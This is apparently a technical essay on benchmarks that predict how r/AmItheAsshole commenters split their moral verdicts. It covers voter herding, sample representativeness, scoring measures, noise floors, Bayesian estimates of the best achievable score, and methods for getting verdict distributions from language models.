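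The influence could be larger or smaller on the forum than in the experiment. It could be larger because participants had already committed to an answer, whereas a commenter can read the thread before forming an opinion. A thread also contains arguments, which may persuade people more than percentages do, and each new comment can influence the next. It could be smaller because a commenter may write a verdict without reading anyone else's, and will rarely see an exact count. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of influence exists, but not how much it has changed the verdicts in any particular thread.

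Upvotes are probably more vulnerable to herding than comments are. Chen and colleagues counted comments partly because forum users tend to follow earlier voters and upvote the majority or official verdict. A benchmark that treats each upvote as a vote has far more votes per anecdote, but each vote is weaker evidence of a person's own judgment.

A split can still be worth predicting when other people's opinions have influenced the voters. Someone who changes their mind after reading a good argument may hold a better-considered view. But the vote then measures opinion after a discussion, and a model given only the story has no access to that discussion.

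### Comparing the forum with other readers

Participants in the experiment gave their first verdicts before they saw the forum's opinion, so those verdicts can help test whether the forum represents other people's views. Chen and colleagues report how many first verdicts matched the forum's majority or minority in the two groups that later saw the forum's split. Of the 2,156 first verdicts in those groups, 1,241 (57.6 percent) agreed with the majority.

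The minority's share of the forum vote averaged 34 percent across the 135 dilemmas. If participants had been a random sample of the forum's commenters, about 66 percent of their verdicts should have matched the majority. If they had tossed coins, 50 percent would have. The actual figure was about 58 percent, roughly halfway between the two. With this many verdicts, sampling error would usually be only 1 or 2 points, so the 8-point gap is probably not due to chance.

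Carelessness is unlikely to explain it. More than half of the participants would have had to answer at random to bring agreement down from 66 to 57.6 percent, but 2,121 of the 2,159 passed all three attention checks. Also, people who answer at random should give a different verdict about half the time when asked again, and in the control group only 3.2 percent did. (Some may simply have remembered and repeated their first answer.)

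There are several better explanations. The participants were different people from the commenters, and they read the stories in 2025 or later, whereas the posts date from 2020 or earlier. They also judged alone, while the commenters could read one another and may have drifted towards the majority. Independent readers would then agree with that majority less often, as these participants did. The totals can't show which explanation is right. Nor can they show whether participants disagreed slightly with the forum on most dilemmas or strongly on a few.

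The dilemmas were also unusually divisive by design, so the gap might be much smaller on ordinary posts. But predicting a split differs most from predicting a majority in divisive cases, and in those cases the forum appears to be a rather poor guide to what these other readers thought.

### Who votes

In August 2026, the forum's own counter showed 2.8 million weekly visitors and 130,000 weekly contributions. At most one visitor in 20 therefore contributed in a given week, and probably fewer, since some people write many comments. The rest only read, and their opinions may differ from those of the contributors.

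If a story's readers are evenly divided, but those who condemn the poster are twice as likely to comment, the recorded vote will be two to one against the poster. Unlike the chance error in a small sample, this bias won't shrink as more people comment. It may differ from thread to thread because people choose which stories to answer, so two stories can have different splits because different sorts of people commented.

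The forum has no census of its commenters, so nobody knows exactly who they are. They write in English, and most of them probably live in Western countries. Yudkin and colleagues' figure for Reddit as a whole suggests that they are also young. Russo and colleagues found that only a limited number of commenters had stated their age and gender, so they also estimated every commenter's age, gender and political leaning from the Reddit forums where that person had posted. They did this by averaging existing scores for how young or old, feminine or masculine, and left- or right-leaning those forums are. These estimates are reasonable guesses, but someone who posts in a forum popular with young men may be neither young nor a man.

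More is known about the people being judged. According to Chen and colleagues, a demographic study by Candia and colleagues (2022) found that male and older posters were more likely to receive negative verdicts. The voters may be prejudiced, or men and older people may post about worse behavior. If the voters are prejudiced, a model that accurately reproduced the forum's verdicts would also reproduce that prejudice.

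Chen and colleagues' participants were not a representative sample of humanity either. All were fluent in English, their average age was 39, and 39 percent lived in the United States, 24 percent in South Africa and 12 percent in the United Kingdom. But because we know where they lived and how old they were, researchers could start with a sample like this one to study how a model's match varies between countries or age groups, which is much harder to do with anonymous commenters.

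### Limiting the claim to the forum

Lourie and colleagues have a good reply to many of these objections, because they define their task as predicting whom a given community would consider to be in the wrong. If the community is r/AmItheAsshole, its members' youth, their eagerness to comment and their habit of reading one another are part of what the model has to predict rather than errors in the data. A company moderating the forum or a sociologist studying it would need these predictions.

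The reply doesn't solve the small-sample problem, and it makes mutual influence harder to deal with in one respect. If influence is part of the target, the same story posted on two different days might attract different early comments and end with different splits. A model can't predict from the story alone which split a particular thread will produce. At best it can predict the average over many repetitions, and the dataset contains only one for each story.

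The limit also makes the scores less useful, because most people who care about them are not interested in the forum for its own sake. Russo and colleagues justify their work by noting that people increasingly ask language models for moral advice, and they present their results as a comparison between models and humans. The people who ask for that advice may have little in common with the forum's commenters. Under the narrower claim, a large error shows only that a model differs from the forum, and the model could still be closer to everyone else. A model that perfectly predicted the first verdicts of Chen and colleagues' participants would have been penalized for it when scored against the forum.

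A good score is equally limited. A model could get part of it by learning the forum's customs, such as how seldom commenters say ESH. It might then do worse at predicting people who judge the same stories in their own words. Any claim based on the score should also give the dates of the posts, since the forum grew from 234 posts in 2014 to almost 135,000 a year by 2020, and its membership must have changed.

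Researchers could test a broader claim by collecting independent verdicts from people whose backgrounds they know. Chen and colleagues have already gathered a modest set, with 4,318 first verdicts on 135 dilemmas. That is about 32 per dilemma, the same as the average in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. If a model came as close to these verdicts as to the forum's, its score would be less likely to depend on the habits of one website. If it matched only the forum's verdicts, it would have learned the forum's opinions but not those of other readers.

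## How a predicted split is scored, and the best score possible

A single predicted verdict is easy to score because it either matches the majority or doesn't. A predicted split is harder to score, and the several measures researchers use can rank the same models differently. The scores also mean little until we know what a perfect predictor would get. Even a perfect predictor would not get a perfect score when an anecdote has only eight or 32 votes.

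### Three predictions for one anecdote

Suppose 60 percent of commenters say NTA (the poster is not at fault) and 40 percent say YTA (the poster is at fault). One predictor always puts 100 percent on the majority verdict, another always predicts 50:50, and a third predicts 60:40. Let h_j be the share of commenters who gave verdict j, and q_j the predicted share.

Majority accuracy is the proportion of anecdotes on which the verdict with the largest predicted share is also the one that most people gave.

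Cross-entropy on vote shares takes the probability that the predictor gave to each commenter's verdict and averages the negative logarithms:

cross-entropy = −Σ_j h_j ln q_j.

Total variation distance can be written in the same notation:

total variation = ½ Σ_j |h_j − q_j|.

It equals the share of people who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions match. With two options, it is the difference between the two NTA shares.

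Jensen-Shannon distance compares both distributions with the midpoint between them, m_j = (h_j + q_j)/2. Riedler and colleagues use the version with a square root and logarithms to base 2, which runs from 0 to 1:

Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½ Σ_j h_j log₂(h_j/m_j) + ½ Σ_j q_j log₂(q_j/m_j)).

| Prediction (NTA:YTA) | Majority correct? | Cross-entropy | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
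|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | Yes | Infinite | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 50:50 | Tie | 0.693 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 60:40 | Yes | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |

Majority accuracy gives a prediction of unanimity the same score as the correct split, as it did with the salesperson and airport stories. The other three measures all rank 60:40 first and 100:0 last.

Even the correct prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.673, because someone who knows the split still can't tell what each commenter will say. The cross-entropy of the 50:50 guess is only 0.020 higher, so small differences can matter.

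### When a confident prediction is wrong

The majority predictor's cross-entropy is infinite because it gave YTA a probability of zero and some people said YTA. A predictor that gives YTA a small probability gets a finite score, but that score grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. On the same anecdote, a prediction of 99 percent NTA scores 1.85, 99.9 percent scores 2.76 and 99.99 percent scores 3.68, while total variation rises only from 0.39 to 0.40. Since a benchmark averages over anecdotes, a few overconfident predictions can outweigh many good ones. Lourie and colleagues include a baseline that puts all its probability on one randomly drawn verdict, but their results don't include its cross-entropy.

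This is a problem for researchers who estimate a model's split by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting its answers. If every answer is NTA, the counted share for YTA is zero. Researchers can avoid an infinite score by adding one imaginary answer for each verdict, but then the score depends on how many times they asked. On the 60:40 anecdote, eight NTAs out of eight become 90 percent and score 0.98, while 32 out of 32 become 97 percent and score 1.43, even though every answer was NTA in both cases. Total variation can be computed without imaginary answers and is 0.40 both times.

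When a model does supply probabilities, calibration can remove much of the penalty. Lourie and colleagues divide each model's scores by a single temperature, chosen on the development set, before they compare cross-entropies. This raises or lowers the confidence of all the model's predictions without changing which verdict it rates most likely. If a model predicted 90:10 whenever people split 60:40, a temperature of about 5.4 would turn its predictions into 60:40 and cut its cross-entropy from 0.98 to 0.67. Calibration makes comparisons between models fairer, but people who use a model normally get the uncalibrated version.

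Cross-entropy can also rank a prediction with the wrong majority above one with the right majority. On the 60:40 anecdote, predictions of 80:20 and 40:60 are both 20 points off. The 80:20 prediction has the right majority but scores 0.778, which is worse than the 0.754 for 40:60. A poor prediction on an anecdote where people mostly agree can also score better than a perfect prediction on one where they are more divided. If people split 95:5, a prediction of 80:20 scores 0.292, while a perfect prediction on a 60:40 anecdote scores 0.673.

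Subtracting the cross-entropy of a perfect prediction solves this last problem. The result, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero for every perfect prediction. In the example, it is 0.094 for the poor prediction on the easy anecdote. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking of models tested on the same anecdotes, because it lowers each model's score by the same amount.

LeWiDi, a series of competitions in which teams predict how annotators disagree, used cross-entropy in its earlier editions. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) write in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that they replaced it after Rizzi and colleagues (2024) found that it had several counterintuitive properties. For unordered categories they chose Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed proportions. This is twice the total variation distance, so readers need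 to check which one a study reports.

Cross-entropy has an important advantage over total variation when votes are few. Its average is lowest for a predictor that gives the true probabilities, however many people vote, and this is not true of total variation. Suppose that 95 percent of the forum would say NTA and eight people comment. A prediction of 95 percent will miss the recorded share by 6.6 points on average, but a prediction of 100 percent will miss by only 5.0, because most such threads are unanimous. Total variation would thus favor the wrong prediction of no dissent. The two measures have different weaknesses, so a benchmark with short threads should report both.

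### More than two verdicts

All these measures treat every confusion between the forum's five verdicts as equally serious. Suppose everyone says ESH (both are at fault). A prediction of 100% YTA (only the poster is at fault) is right about the poster and wrong about the other party, while a prediction of 100% NAH (nobody is at fault) is wrong about both. The total variation distance is still 1 in both cases.

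Leonardelli and colleagues faced a similar problem with rating scales, where predicting 5 instead of 6 is a smaller mistake than predicting 1. They used Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each piece of probability that must move by the distance it moves. The forum's verdicts don't form a single scale, but a researcher could define the distance between two verdicts as the number of people who are at fault under one verdict but not the other. ESH would be one step from YTA and two from NAH. INFO, which asks for more information, doesn't fit naturally into this scheme.

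Jensen-Shannon results need a separate check because some studies leave out the square root and report the divergence instead of the distance. For the majority predictor in the table, the divergence is 0.24 and the distance is 0.49. A reader who compared one study's divergence with another's distance could easily mistake the first study's model for a much better one.

### Which anecdotes divide people, and by how much

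To send disputed cases to a human moderator, a model mainly has to recognise which cases are disputed, but to report public opinion it has to predict the actual percentages. Ni and colleagues therefore use two measures.

If p is the share of people who choose one of two labels, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0 when everyone agrees. Ni and colleagues calculate this variance for the human answers and for the model's predictions on each item, then take the Pearson correlation between the two lists. A correlation near 1 means the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people disagree more. Their second measure, which they call distributional alignment, is the average absolute difference between the human and predicted shares, which equals the average total variation distance when there are two options.

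Here are three invented predictors on four invented anecdotes. The percentages are shares for NTA.

| | Anecdote 1 | Anecdote 2 | Anecdote 3 | Anecdote 4 | Average distance | Correlation of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 85% | 70% | 55% | | |
| Always 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.14 | Undefined |
| Overconfident | 99% | 97% | 93% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Sides reversed | 5% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 0.53 | 1.00 |

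The predictor that always predicts 75 percent has the smallest average distance but doesn't show which anecdotes are divisive. The overconfident one underestimates dissent everywhere, yet a moderator could still use it to rank the anecdotes correctly by how divisive they are. The last one predicts the exact amount of disagreement but picks the wrong majority every time. Nobody should report the correlation alone, because this predictor's correlation is perfect despite that error.

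Ni and colleagues also choose the measure to suit the items. They calculate the correlation only on a random sample, which contains both easy and divisive items. They measure distance on both that sample and a second set, where the minority made up between a third and half of the annotators. Nearly every item in the second set has a high variance, so there is little difference between items for a correlation to measure, and the majority label is doubtful.

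The variance formula covers only two options. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses entropy, −Σ_j h_j log₂ h_j, which measures spread over any number of labels, and correlates the human and predicted entropies. The study also scores models by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which could favor the one model trained on it. The correlation guards against this bias because none of the models was trained to maximise it.

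A model can match the majority label on most items and still be poor at predicting how much people disagree. When Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models on statements paired with written captions, two of the models matched the human majority on 91 percent of items. But the spread of the models' probabilities was only weakly related to human uncertainty, with a median rank correlation of 0.235. Some of that weakness may come from the human data, because five annotators per item give only a rough estimate of disagreement. Even a perfect predictor's correlation would therefore fall short of 1.

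### The error that a perfect predictor would make

Suppose we draw two separate groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population. By the earlier formula for chance error, the NTA share in each group has a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. The difference between the two shares has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 12.5 points. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so chance alone will make the two groups differ by about 10 points on average.

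A perfect predictor does better than a second group of people, because it knows the population's true share and only the recorded votes are noisy. Its average distance from 32 votes is about 7 points. This is the noise floor, the error that remains when the prediction is exactly right. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, give a general formula for n people and any number of options:

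expected total variation ≈ ½ √(2/(πn)) Σ_j √(p_j(1 − p_j)).

The table gives the average distance in percentage points for two options.

| Votes per anecdote | Perfect predictor, 50:50 population | Perfect predictor, 90:10 population | Two separate groups, 50:50 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 9 | 20 |
| 32 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 406 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The floor is higher on divisive anecdotes, so if a model's error rises as consensus falls, even a perfect model would show part of that increase. The average floor would be about 5.5 points in a dataset with 32 votes per anecdote and true shares spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The Moral Dilemma Dataset roughly fits this description, so 5.5 points is a reasonable estimate of its floor. More options also raise the floor. With 32 votes and the overall shares of the five verdicts in Scruples, it is about 11 points.

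Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested how well models simulate particular groups of American survey respondents, some as small as 20 people. They checked the formula by randomly splitting real groups in half. The halves differed by 1 to 2 percent more than the formula predicts.

With the floor subtracted, the models' average error was lower for unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists, than for common ones. The raw error made the models seem to do worst on unusual combinations, where it averaged 0.277. But few such people had taken the survey, and chance accounted for about 0.099 of that error, leaving 0.178.

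Subtracting the floor is only an approximation, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge, because chance errors partly cancel real ones. Suppose a model is 25 points off on an evenly divided anecdote with 32 votes. Its average recorded error will still be about 25 points, so subtracting the 7-point floor would understate its error. If the model is 5 points off, its average recorded error will be about 8 points, and subtracting the floor leaves only 1. Squared errors avoid this problem because, on average, the squared difference from the recorded share is the true squared difference plus p(1 − p)/n, and researchers can subtract an estimate of p(1 − p)/n.

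Another approach is to compare people with people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation distance of 0.49 between the labels of a group of models and those of human annotators. By comparison, the distance was 0.45 between two sets of human annotators, and 0.75 between randomised model answers and the human ones. The models may still have been far from the best possible score. Two halves of a group differ by about twice the noise floor for the whole group, because each half has fewer people and both are noisy. If each comparison between people used half of the annotators on each side, while the models were compared with all of them, a perfect predictor would have scored about 0.22.

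### Estimating the best achievable score

The formula for the noise floor covers only total variation distance. Lourie and colleagues devised an estimator of the best possible score that works for most measures, called BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). They wanted to replace human performance, the usual target in language tests, because it is hard to get people to state a whole distribution, and a person who names one verdict will often disagree with the majority on divisive cases. On the Scruples test anecdotes, humans scored an F1 of 0.490, averaged over the five verdicts, while the estimated best score was 0.707.

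Let p_ij be the probability that a randomly chosen commenter gives anecdote i verdict j. If N_i people comment independently, the numbers of votes Y_ij follow a multinomial distribution, which describes repeated rolls of a die with unequal faces. The ideal predictor, or oracle, knows every p_ij but not how the particular commenters voted. It predicts p_ij, and its cross-entropy over n anecdotes is

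−(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j (Y_ij/N_i) ln p_ij.

We can't calculate the best achievable score directly because nobody knows the true p_ij. Using the recorded share, Y_ij/N_i, instead of p_ij makes that score look too good, since it assumes that the oracle also foresaw who would happen to comment. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a similar result for the error rate in predicting single labels. On average, using recorded shares never overestimates the lowest possible error rate and usually underestimates it. The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of votes for clear-cut items, but only in proportion to the square root of that number for evenly divided ones.

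Lourie and colleagues instead consider all the true splits that could have produced the votes. They begin with a prior, a Dirichlet distribution that describes how common different splits are before we look at an anecdote's votes. The density of a split with verdict shares p_j is proportional to Π_j p_j^(α_j − 1). With two verdicts and both α's equal to 1, every split is equally likely. Larger equal α's favor even splits, and values below 1 favor near-unanimity.

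The researchers don't choose the α's by hand. They take the values that make the vote counts in the whole dataset most probable, which means maximising

Π_i [Γ(A)/Γ(A + N_i)] Π_j [Γ(α_j + Y_ij)/Γ(α_j)], where A = Σ_j α_j.

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Factors that don't involve the α's are left out because they don't affect the answer.

The Dirichlet distribution is convenient because the votes simply add to it. After we see anecdote i's votes, the plausible true splits follow another Dirichlet distribution, called the posterior, with parameters α_j + Y_ij. The α's thus work like imaginary votes that everyone starts with. The best achievable score is the oracle's average loss over this posterior:

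best cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j (Y_ij/N_i) E[ln p_ij | Y_i, α].

The Scruples paper's printed formula for cross-entropy omits the minus sign and the division by n. As printed, it would give about −1,855 for the 2,500 test anecdotes, but the paper reports 0.742. Lourie and colleagues compute the average by drawing 2,000 to 10,000 sets of probabilities from the posterior and scoring each as if it were the oracle's prediction. The same procedure works for accuracy or F1 if the oracle predicts its most likely verdict.

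### The estimate for a five-to-three vote

In the airport story, five of eight commenters said NTA. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the NTA share has parameters 5 + 1 = 6 and 3 + 1 = 4. For whole-number parameters a and b, the average of −ln p is 1/a + 1/(a + 1) + … + 1/(a + b − 1). This gives

- for NTA: 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 = 0.546
- for YTA: 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 = 0.996

Weighting these by the recorded shares gives 0.625 × 0.546 + 0.375 × 0.996, or about 0.714.

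The oracle can score worse than a 50:50 guess on a single anecdote. A five-to-three vote for the sister could easily come from a forum where only 45 percent side with her. The oracle would then predict 45 percent and score 0.723, while a 50:50 guess would do better by luck, scoring 0.693. The oracle's advantage appears over many anecdotes, which we can show by working out every possible vote among eight people.

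| Vote | Score using recorded shares | Estimated best score |
|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 7–1 | 0.377 | 0.435 |
| 6–2 | 0.562 | 0.616 |
| 5–3 | 0.662 | 0.714 |
| 4–4 | 0.693 | 0.746 |
| Average over all nine outcomes | 0.433 | 0.500 |

With a uniform prior, all nine outcomes from 8–0 to 0–8 are equally likely. The oracle's true average is 0.5, and the estimator recovers it. Using the recorded shares instead gives 0.433, which no predictor could reach without seeing the votes.

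The choice of prior matters most for unanimous threads. If both α's were 5, meaning that most anecdotes divide people fairly evenly, the estimate for a five-to-three vote would fall only slightly, to 0.699. The estimate for an eight-to-zero vote would rise from 0.111 to 0.336, because the unanimity would then probably be due to chance.

Accuracy also has a ceiling. With the uniform prior, there is about a 25 percent chance that most of the forum disagrees with the five who sided with the sister, in which case the oracle would give the "wrong" answer. The Allen Institute for AI's web page *What's the BEST performance on your data?* calculates these estimates. In its example of two items, with votes of three to one and four to nothing, the estimated best accuracy is 0.888.

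For the Scruples test set, the estimated best cross-entropy is 0.742 on the anecdotes, which have five verdicts, and 0.498 on the paired actions, which have two options. For comparison, a predictor that gave all five verdicts equal probability would score ln 5, or 1.609, on the anecdotes. One that always gave the forum's overall shares should score about 1.13, judging by how common each verdict is. Lourie and colleagues also list 1.609 for this second baseline, which is hard to reconcile with their own frequencies. Anyone who measures progress from 1.609 will probably count some improvement that a model could achieve without reading the story.

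### Testing the estimator

Lourie and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data because the true splits behind real votes are unknown. They generated true splits, drew votes from them, and compared the estimate with the oracle's actual score. The first simulation imitated the Scruples anecdotes. The second gave each item only three votes, as many annotation projects do. The third drew the true splits from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, so the estimator's prior had the wrong shape.

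| Simulation | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 | Error for cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the Scruples anecdotes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three votes per item | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Prior of the wrong shape | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These errors are small, and the third simulation suggests that the shape of the prior is not a serious problem. But the estimator also assumes that votes are independent and that the number of votes on an anecdote is unrelated to the verdicts. The simulations don't seem to test either assumption, and votes on a forum may well violate both.

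If the forum is split 60:40 in favor of NTA on every story, but everyone copies the first commenter, every thread will be unanimous, with six in ten all NTA and the rest all YTA. The estimator will then give a best cross-entropy close to zero, as if opinion were never divided. But a predictor that sees only the story has no information about who will comment first, so its best prediction is 60:40 every time, for an average score of 0.673.

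Real commenters influence one another much less than this, but the error is in the same direction. Influence makes each thread's split partly accidental, and the estimate is calculated as if a perfect predictor could foresee the accidental part. The 0.742 figure for Scruples is therefore probably too low, and models may be closer to the real limit than they appear.

The link between the number of votes and the verdicts is harder to assess. If divisive stories attract more comments, using a single prior for all threads will make short threads look more divisive than they are and long threads look less divisive. The error is larger for short threads because they have fewer votes to outweigh the prior. It could partly offset the error from mutual influence.

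### When a model beats the best achievable score

A limit can also be too lenient if the votes behind it were collected under different conditions from the labels used for scoring. Ushio and colleagues describe a case with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Its original labels effectively describe the full-size images, but a later project collected about 50 labels per photograph from people who saw only the shrunken versions. These people disagreed more, and the estimated lowest possible error rate was higher than that of an existing model. A moral benchmark could have the same problem if its limit came from paid readers and its scoring labels came from the forum.

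*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) guards against a related error by dividing each item's annotators into two groups. One group's labels set the limit and the other's score the model, so chance features of the scoring labels can't inflate the limit. This is a drawback when an anecdote has only eight votes, because each group then has four. Under a fixed rule, the study treats any model score that beats the limit by more than the margin of error as a warning of a badly estimated limit, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, and never as evidence of superhuman ability.

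Leaked votes would produce this pattern on a moral benchmark. A model that had memorised the recorded votes could score 0.662 on the airport story by predicting the recorded shares, where the estimated best is 0.714. It would average 0.433 over all the possible eight-vote threads in the table, compared with 0.500 for an oracle given the forum's true opinion on every story.

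## How a verdict distribution is obtained from a model

Researchers can get a predicted split of verdicts from a model in at least six ways, and the same model can score well or poorly depending on which they choose. The table shows what each would involve for the airport story, where five commenters said NTA (the poster is not at fault) and three said YTA (the poster is at fault).

| Method | What researchers do |
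|---|---|
| Trained predictor | Train a model on other anecdotes and their votes, then have it predict the shares for this one |
| Answer-token probabilities | Ask for a verdict and read the probability of each possible answer before the software draws one |
| Repeated sampling | Ask for a verdict many times and count the answers |
| Stated split | Ask what percentage of people would give each verdict |
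| Personas | Ask for the verdicts of imagined people of various ages, genders or politics, and count them |
| Panel of models | Ask several different models for a verdict and pool the answers |

A trained predictor and a stated split both predict other people's verdicts. With the other methods, researchers usually ask the model for a verdict on the case and treat the variation in the answers as if it were such a prediction.

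### Training a model on vote counts

Lourie and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), on the training anecdotes in Scruples. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task.

For anecdote i, the network produces a number z_ij for each verdict j. Its last layer normally converts these numbers into shares with the softmax function, which is the temperature formula with T set to 1:

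q_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_k exp(z_ik).

A share of 50 percent from this layer could mean either that commenters will divide evenly or that they will all agree but the model is uncertain which verdict they will choose.

To separate the predicted split from the model's confidence in it, Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer to output the parameters (α's) of a Dirichlet distribution over possible splits. They had used the same distribution to estimate the best achievable score, but with a single set of α's for the whole dataset. Here the network produces a new set for each anecdote, with α_ij = exp(z_ij). The predicted share for a verdict is α_ij/A_i, where A_i is the sum of the anecdote's α's. This share equals the softmax share, and A_i indicates how firmly the model predicts it.

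The three outputs below all predict 50 percent for NTA. The other columns are calculated with the formula after the table, which gives the probability of a vote count.

| α for NTA and YTA | Chance that eight votes are unanimous | Chance of a four-to-four tie | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1% | 26% | People are divided |
| 1 and 1 | 22% | 11% | Every split is equally likely |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 79% | 2% | People mostly agree, but the model can't tell on what |

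If N_i people vote and Y_ij of them give verdict j, the probability of those counts is

P(Y_i | α_i) = [N_i! / Π_j Y_ij!] × [Γ(A_i) / Γ(A_i + N_i)] × Π_j [Γ(α_ij + Y_ij) / Γ(α_ij)].

This is the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood. Training minimises −Σ_i ln P(Y_i | α_i), which uses the vote counts directly, so no one has to pick a majority verdict. The Scruples paper prints Γ(N_i) and Γ(Y_ij) where the standard form has the factorials N_i! and Y_ij!. Since n! equals Γ(n + 1), each printed argument is one too small, and the formula breaks down when a verdict has no votes, because Γ(0) is infinite. The error wouldn't affect training, because these factors don't depend on the α's.

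The layer's measure of doubt is less reliable than the table suggests, because it can also reflect commenters copying one another. If they do, threads will be more lopsided than the forum's independent opinions, and a network trained on them will learn to output small α's. Those α's would suggest that the model's prediction of the forum's average opinion was uncertain, even though it might be accurate. The published scores don't test the measure, since they use only the predicted shares. Researchers could test it by checking how much probability the model gave to the actual vote counts on new anecdotes.

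### What the 2020 models achieved

The best model, RoBERTa with the Dirichlet layer, had a cross-entropy of 1.030 on the test anecdotes. A uniform guess scores 1.609 and the best achievable score is an estimated 0.742, so the model closed two-thirds of the gap between them. But a predictor that always gave the forum's overall verdict shares should score about 1.13, and the model closed only about a quarter of the gap between that score and the best achievable one.

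The Dirichlet layer itself contributed little. Lourie and colleagues compared four ways of training RoBERTa, using the development anecdotes.

| Training target | Cross-entropy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict only | 1.043 | 0.278 |
| Vote shares, each anecdote weighted equally | 1.027 | 0.346 |
| Every vote as a separate example | 1.045 | 0.239 |
| Vote counts with the Dirichlet layer | 1.027 | 0.296 |

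Training on vote shares with an ordinary softmax did just as well on cross-entropy and better at predicting the most common verdict. The gain over majority training therefore seems to come from keeping the minority's votes, regardless of the output layer. Treating every vote as a separate example removed that gain, probably because some anecdotes have thousands more votes than others and dominated the training.

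The same kind of model did much better on the paired actions, where workers chose the less ethical of two short phrases. It scored 0.566, closing about 65 percent of the gap between a uniform guess (0.693) and the best achievable score (0.498). Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models had more trouble with long, complicated stories than with basic moral judgments. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since models that handle long stories far better have replaced both.

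### Later trained predictors

More recent work fine-tunes conversational models, mostly on opinion surveys. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) describes a typical method. The model reads a survey question and a description of a group, such as people living in the southern United States, and learns to predict the share of the group that chose each answer. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual shares, which amounts to the same objective as training on the vote shares in Scruples.

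A predictor can do well because it has learned how people answer a particular question or because it can anticipate answers to new ones. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes between cases where researchers have a few answers to a question and want a better estimate of the rest, and cases where they have none. A moral benchmark normally tests the second, harder case, because every test anecdote is new. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models had more difficulty with unseen questions than with unseen countries.

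*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can both help and harm a very small model. Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, on 70 percent of 1,506 American survey questions, and measured error as Wasserstein distance along the response scale.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
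| Fine-tuned model, on unseen questions | 0.13 |
| A separate temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last method chooses the temperature for each question using the human answers to that question, so it cannot be used to predict them. Fine-tuning clearly improved on the single temperature, including on questions outside the training set. Unlike changing the temperature, fine-tuning can also change how the model ranks the answers.

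Training on one survey topic also improved predictions on nearly every other topic. But the model trained on the full set got worse at multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. When Jo instead trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it got better at those questions but cut off about one in three short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. It may therefore be better to train a separate model to predict moral disagreement than to alter a general assistant.

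These later studies show that the approach can work on new questions, but none of them used moral anecdotes, so they don't show how close it would come to the best achievable score on Scruples.

### Reading the probabilities of answer tokens

Suppose we give a model the airport story and tell it to answer A for NTA or B for YTA. We can take the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, rescale them to add up to 1, and treat them as the predicted split. This takes a single query and has no sampling error, but it requires access to the probabilities, which some providers withhold.

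For a model that answers immediately, repeated sampling at temperature 1 estimates these probabilities, but less precisely. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the two methods can give different results, because each sample may follow a different line of reasoning.

Meister and colleagues compared this method with two others. They gave five models questions from an American survey, an international survey and a new survey about books, and asked each model to represent a group, such as Democrats. The models stated percentages, wrote a string of 30 sample answers in one reply, or chose an answer while the researchers read the token probabilities. The researchers also tried adjusting the temperature for the token probabilities. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

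| Model | Stated percentages | 30 sample answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | | |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | | |

Giving every option the same probability scored 0.363. GPT-4 did much worse than this when measured by its token probabilities, but was among the best models tested when measured by its stated percentages. A study that used only token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 could not predict how these groups answer.

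The adjusted temperature halved GPT-4's error, which suggests that the model ranked the options sensibly but gave the top one far too much probability. It reduced Llama 3's error only slightly, so overconfidence cannot have been the only problem there.

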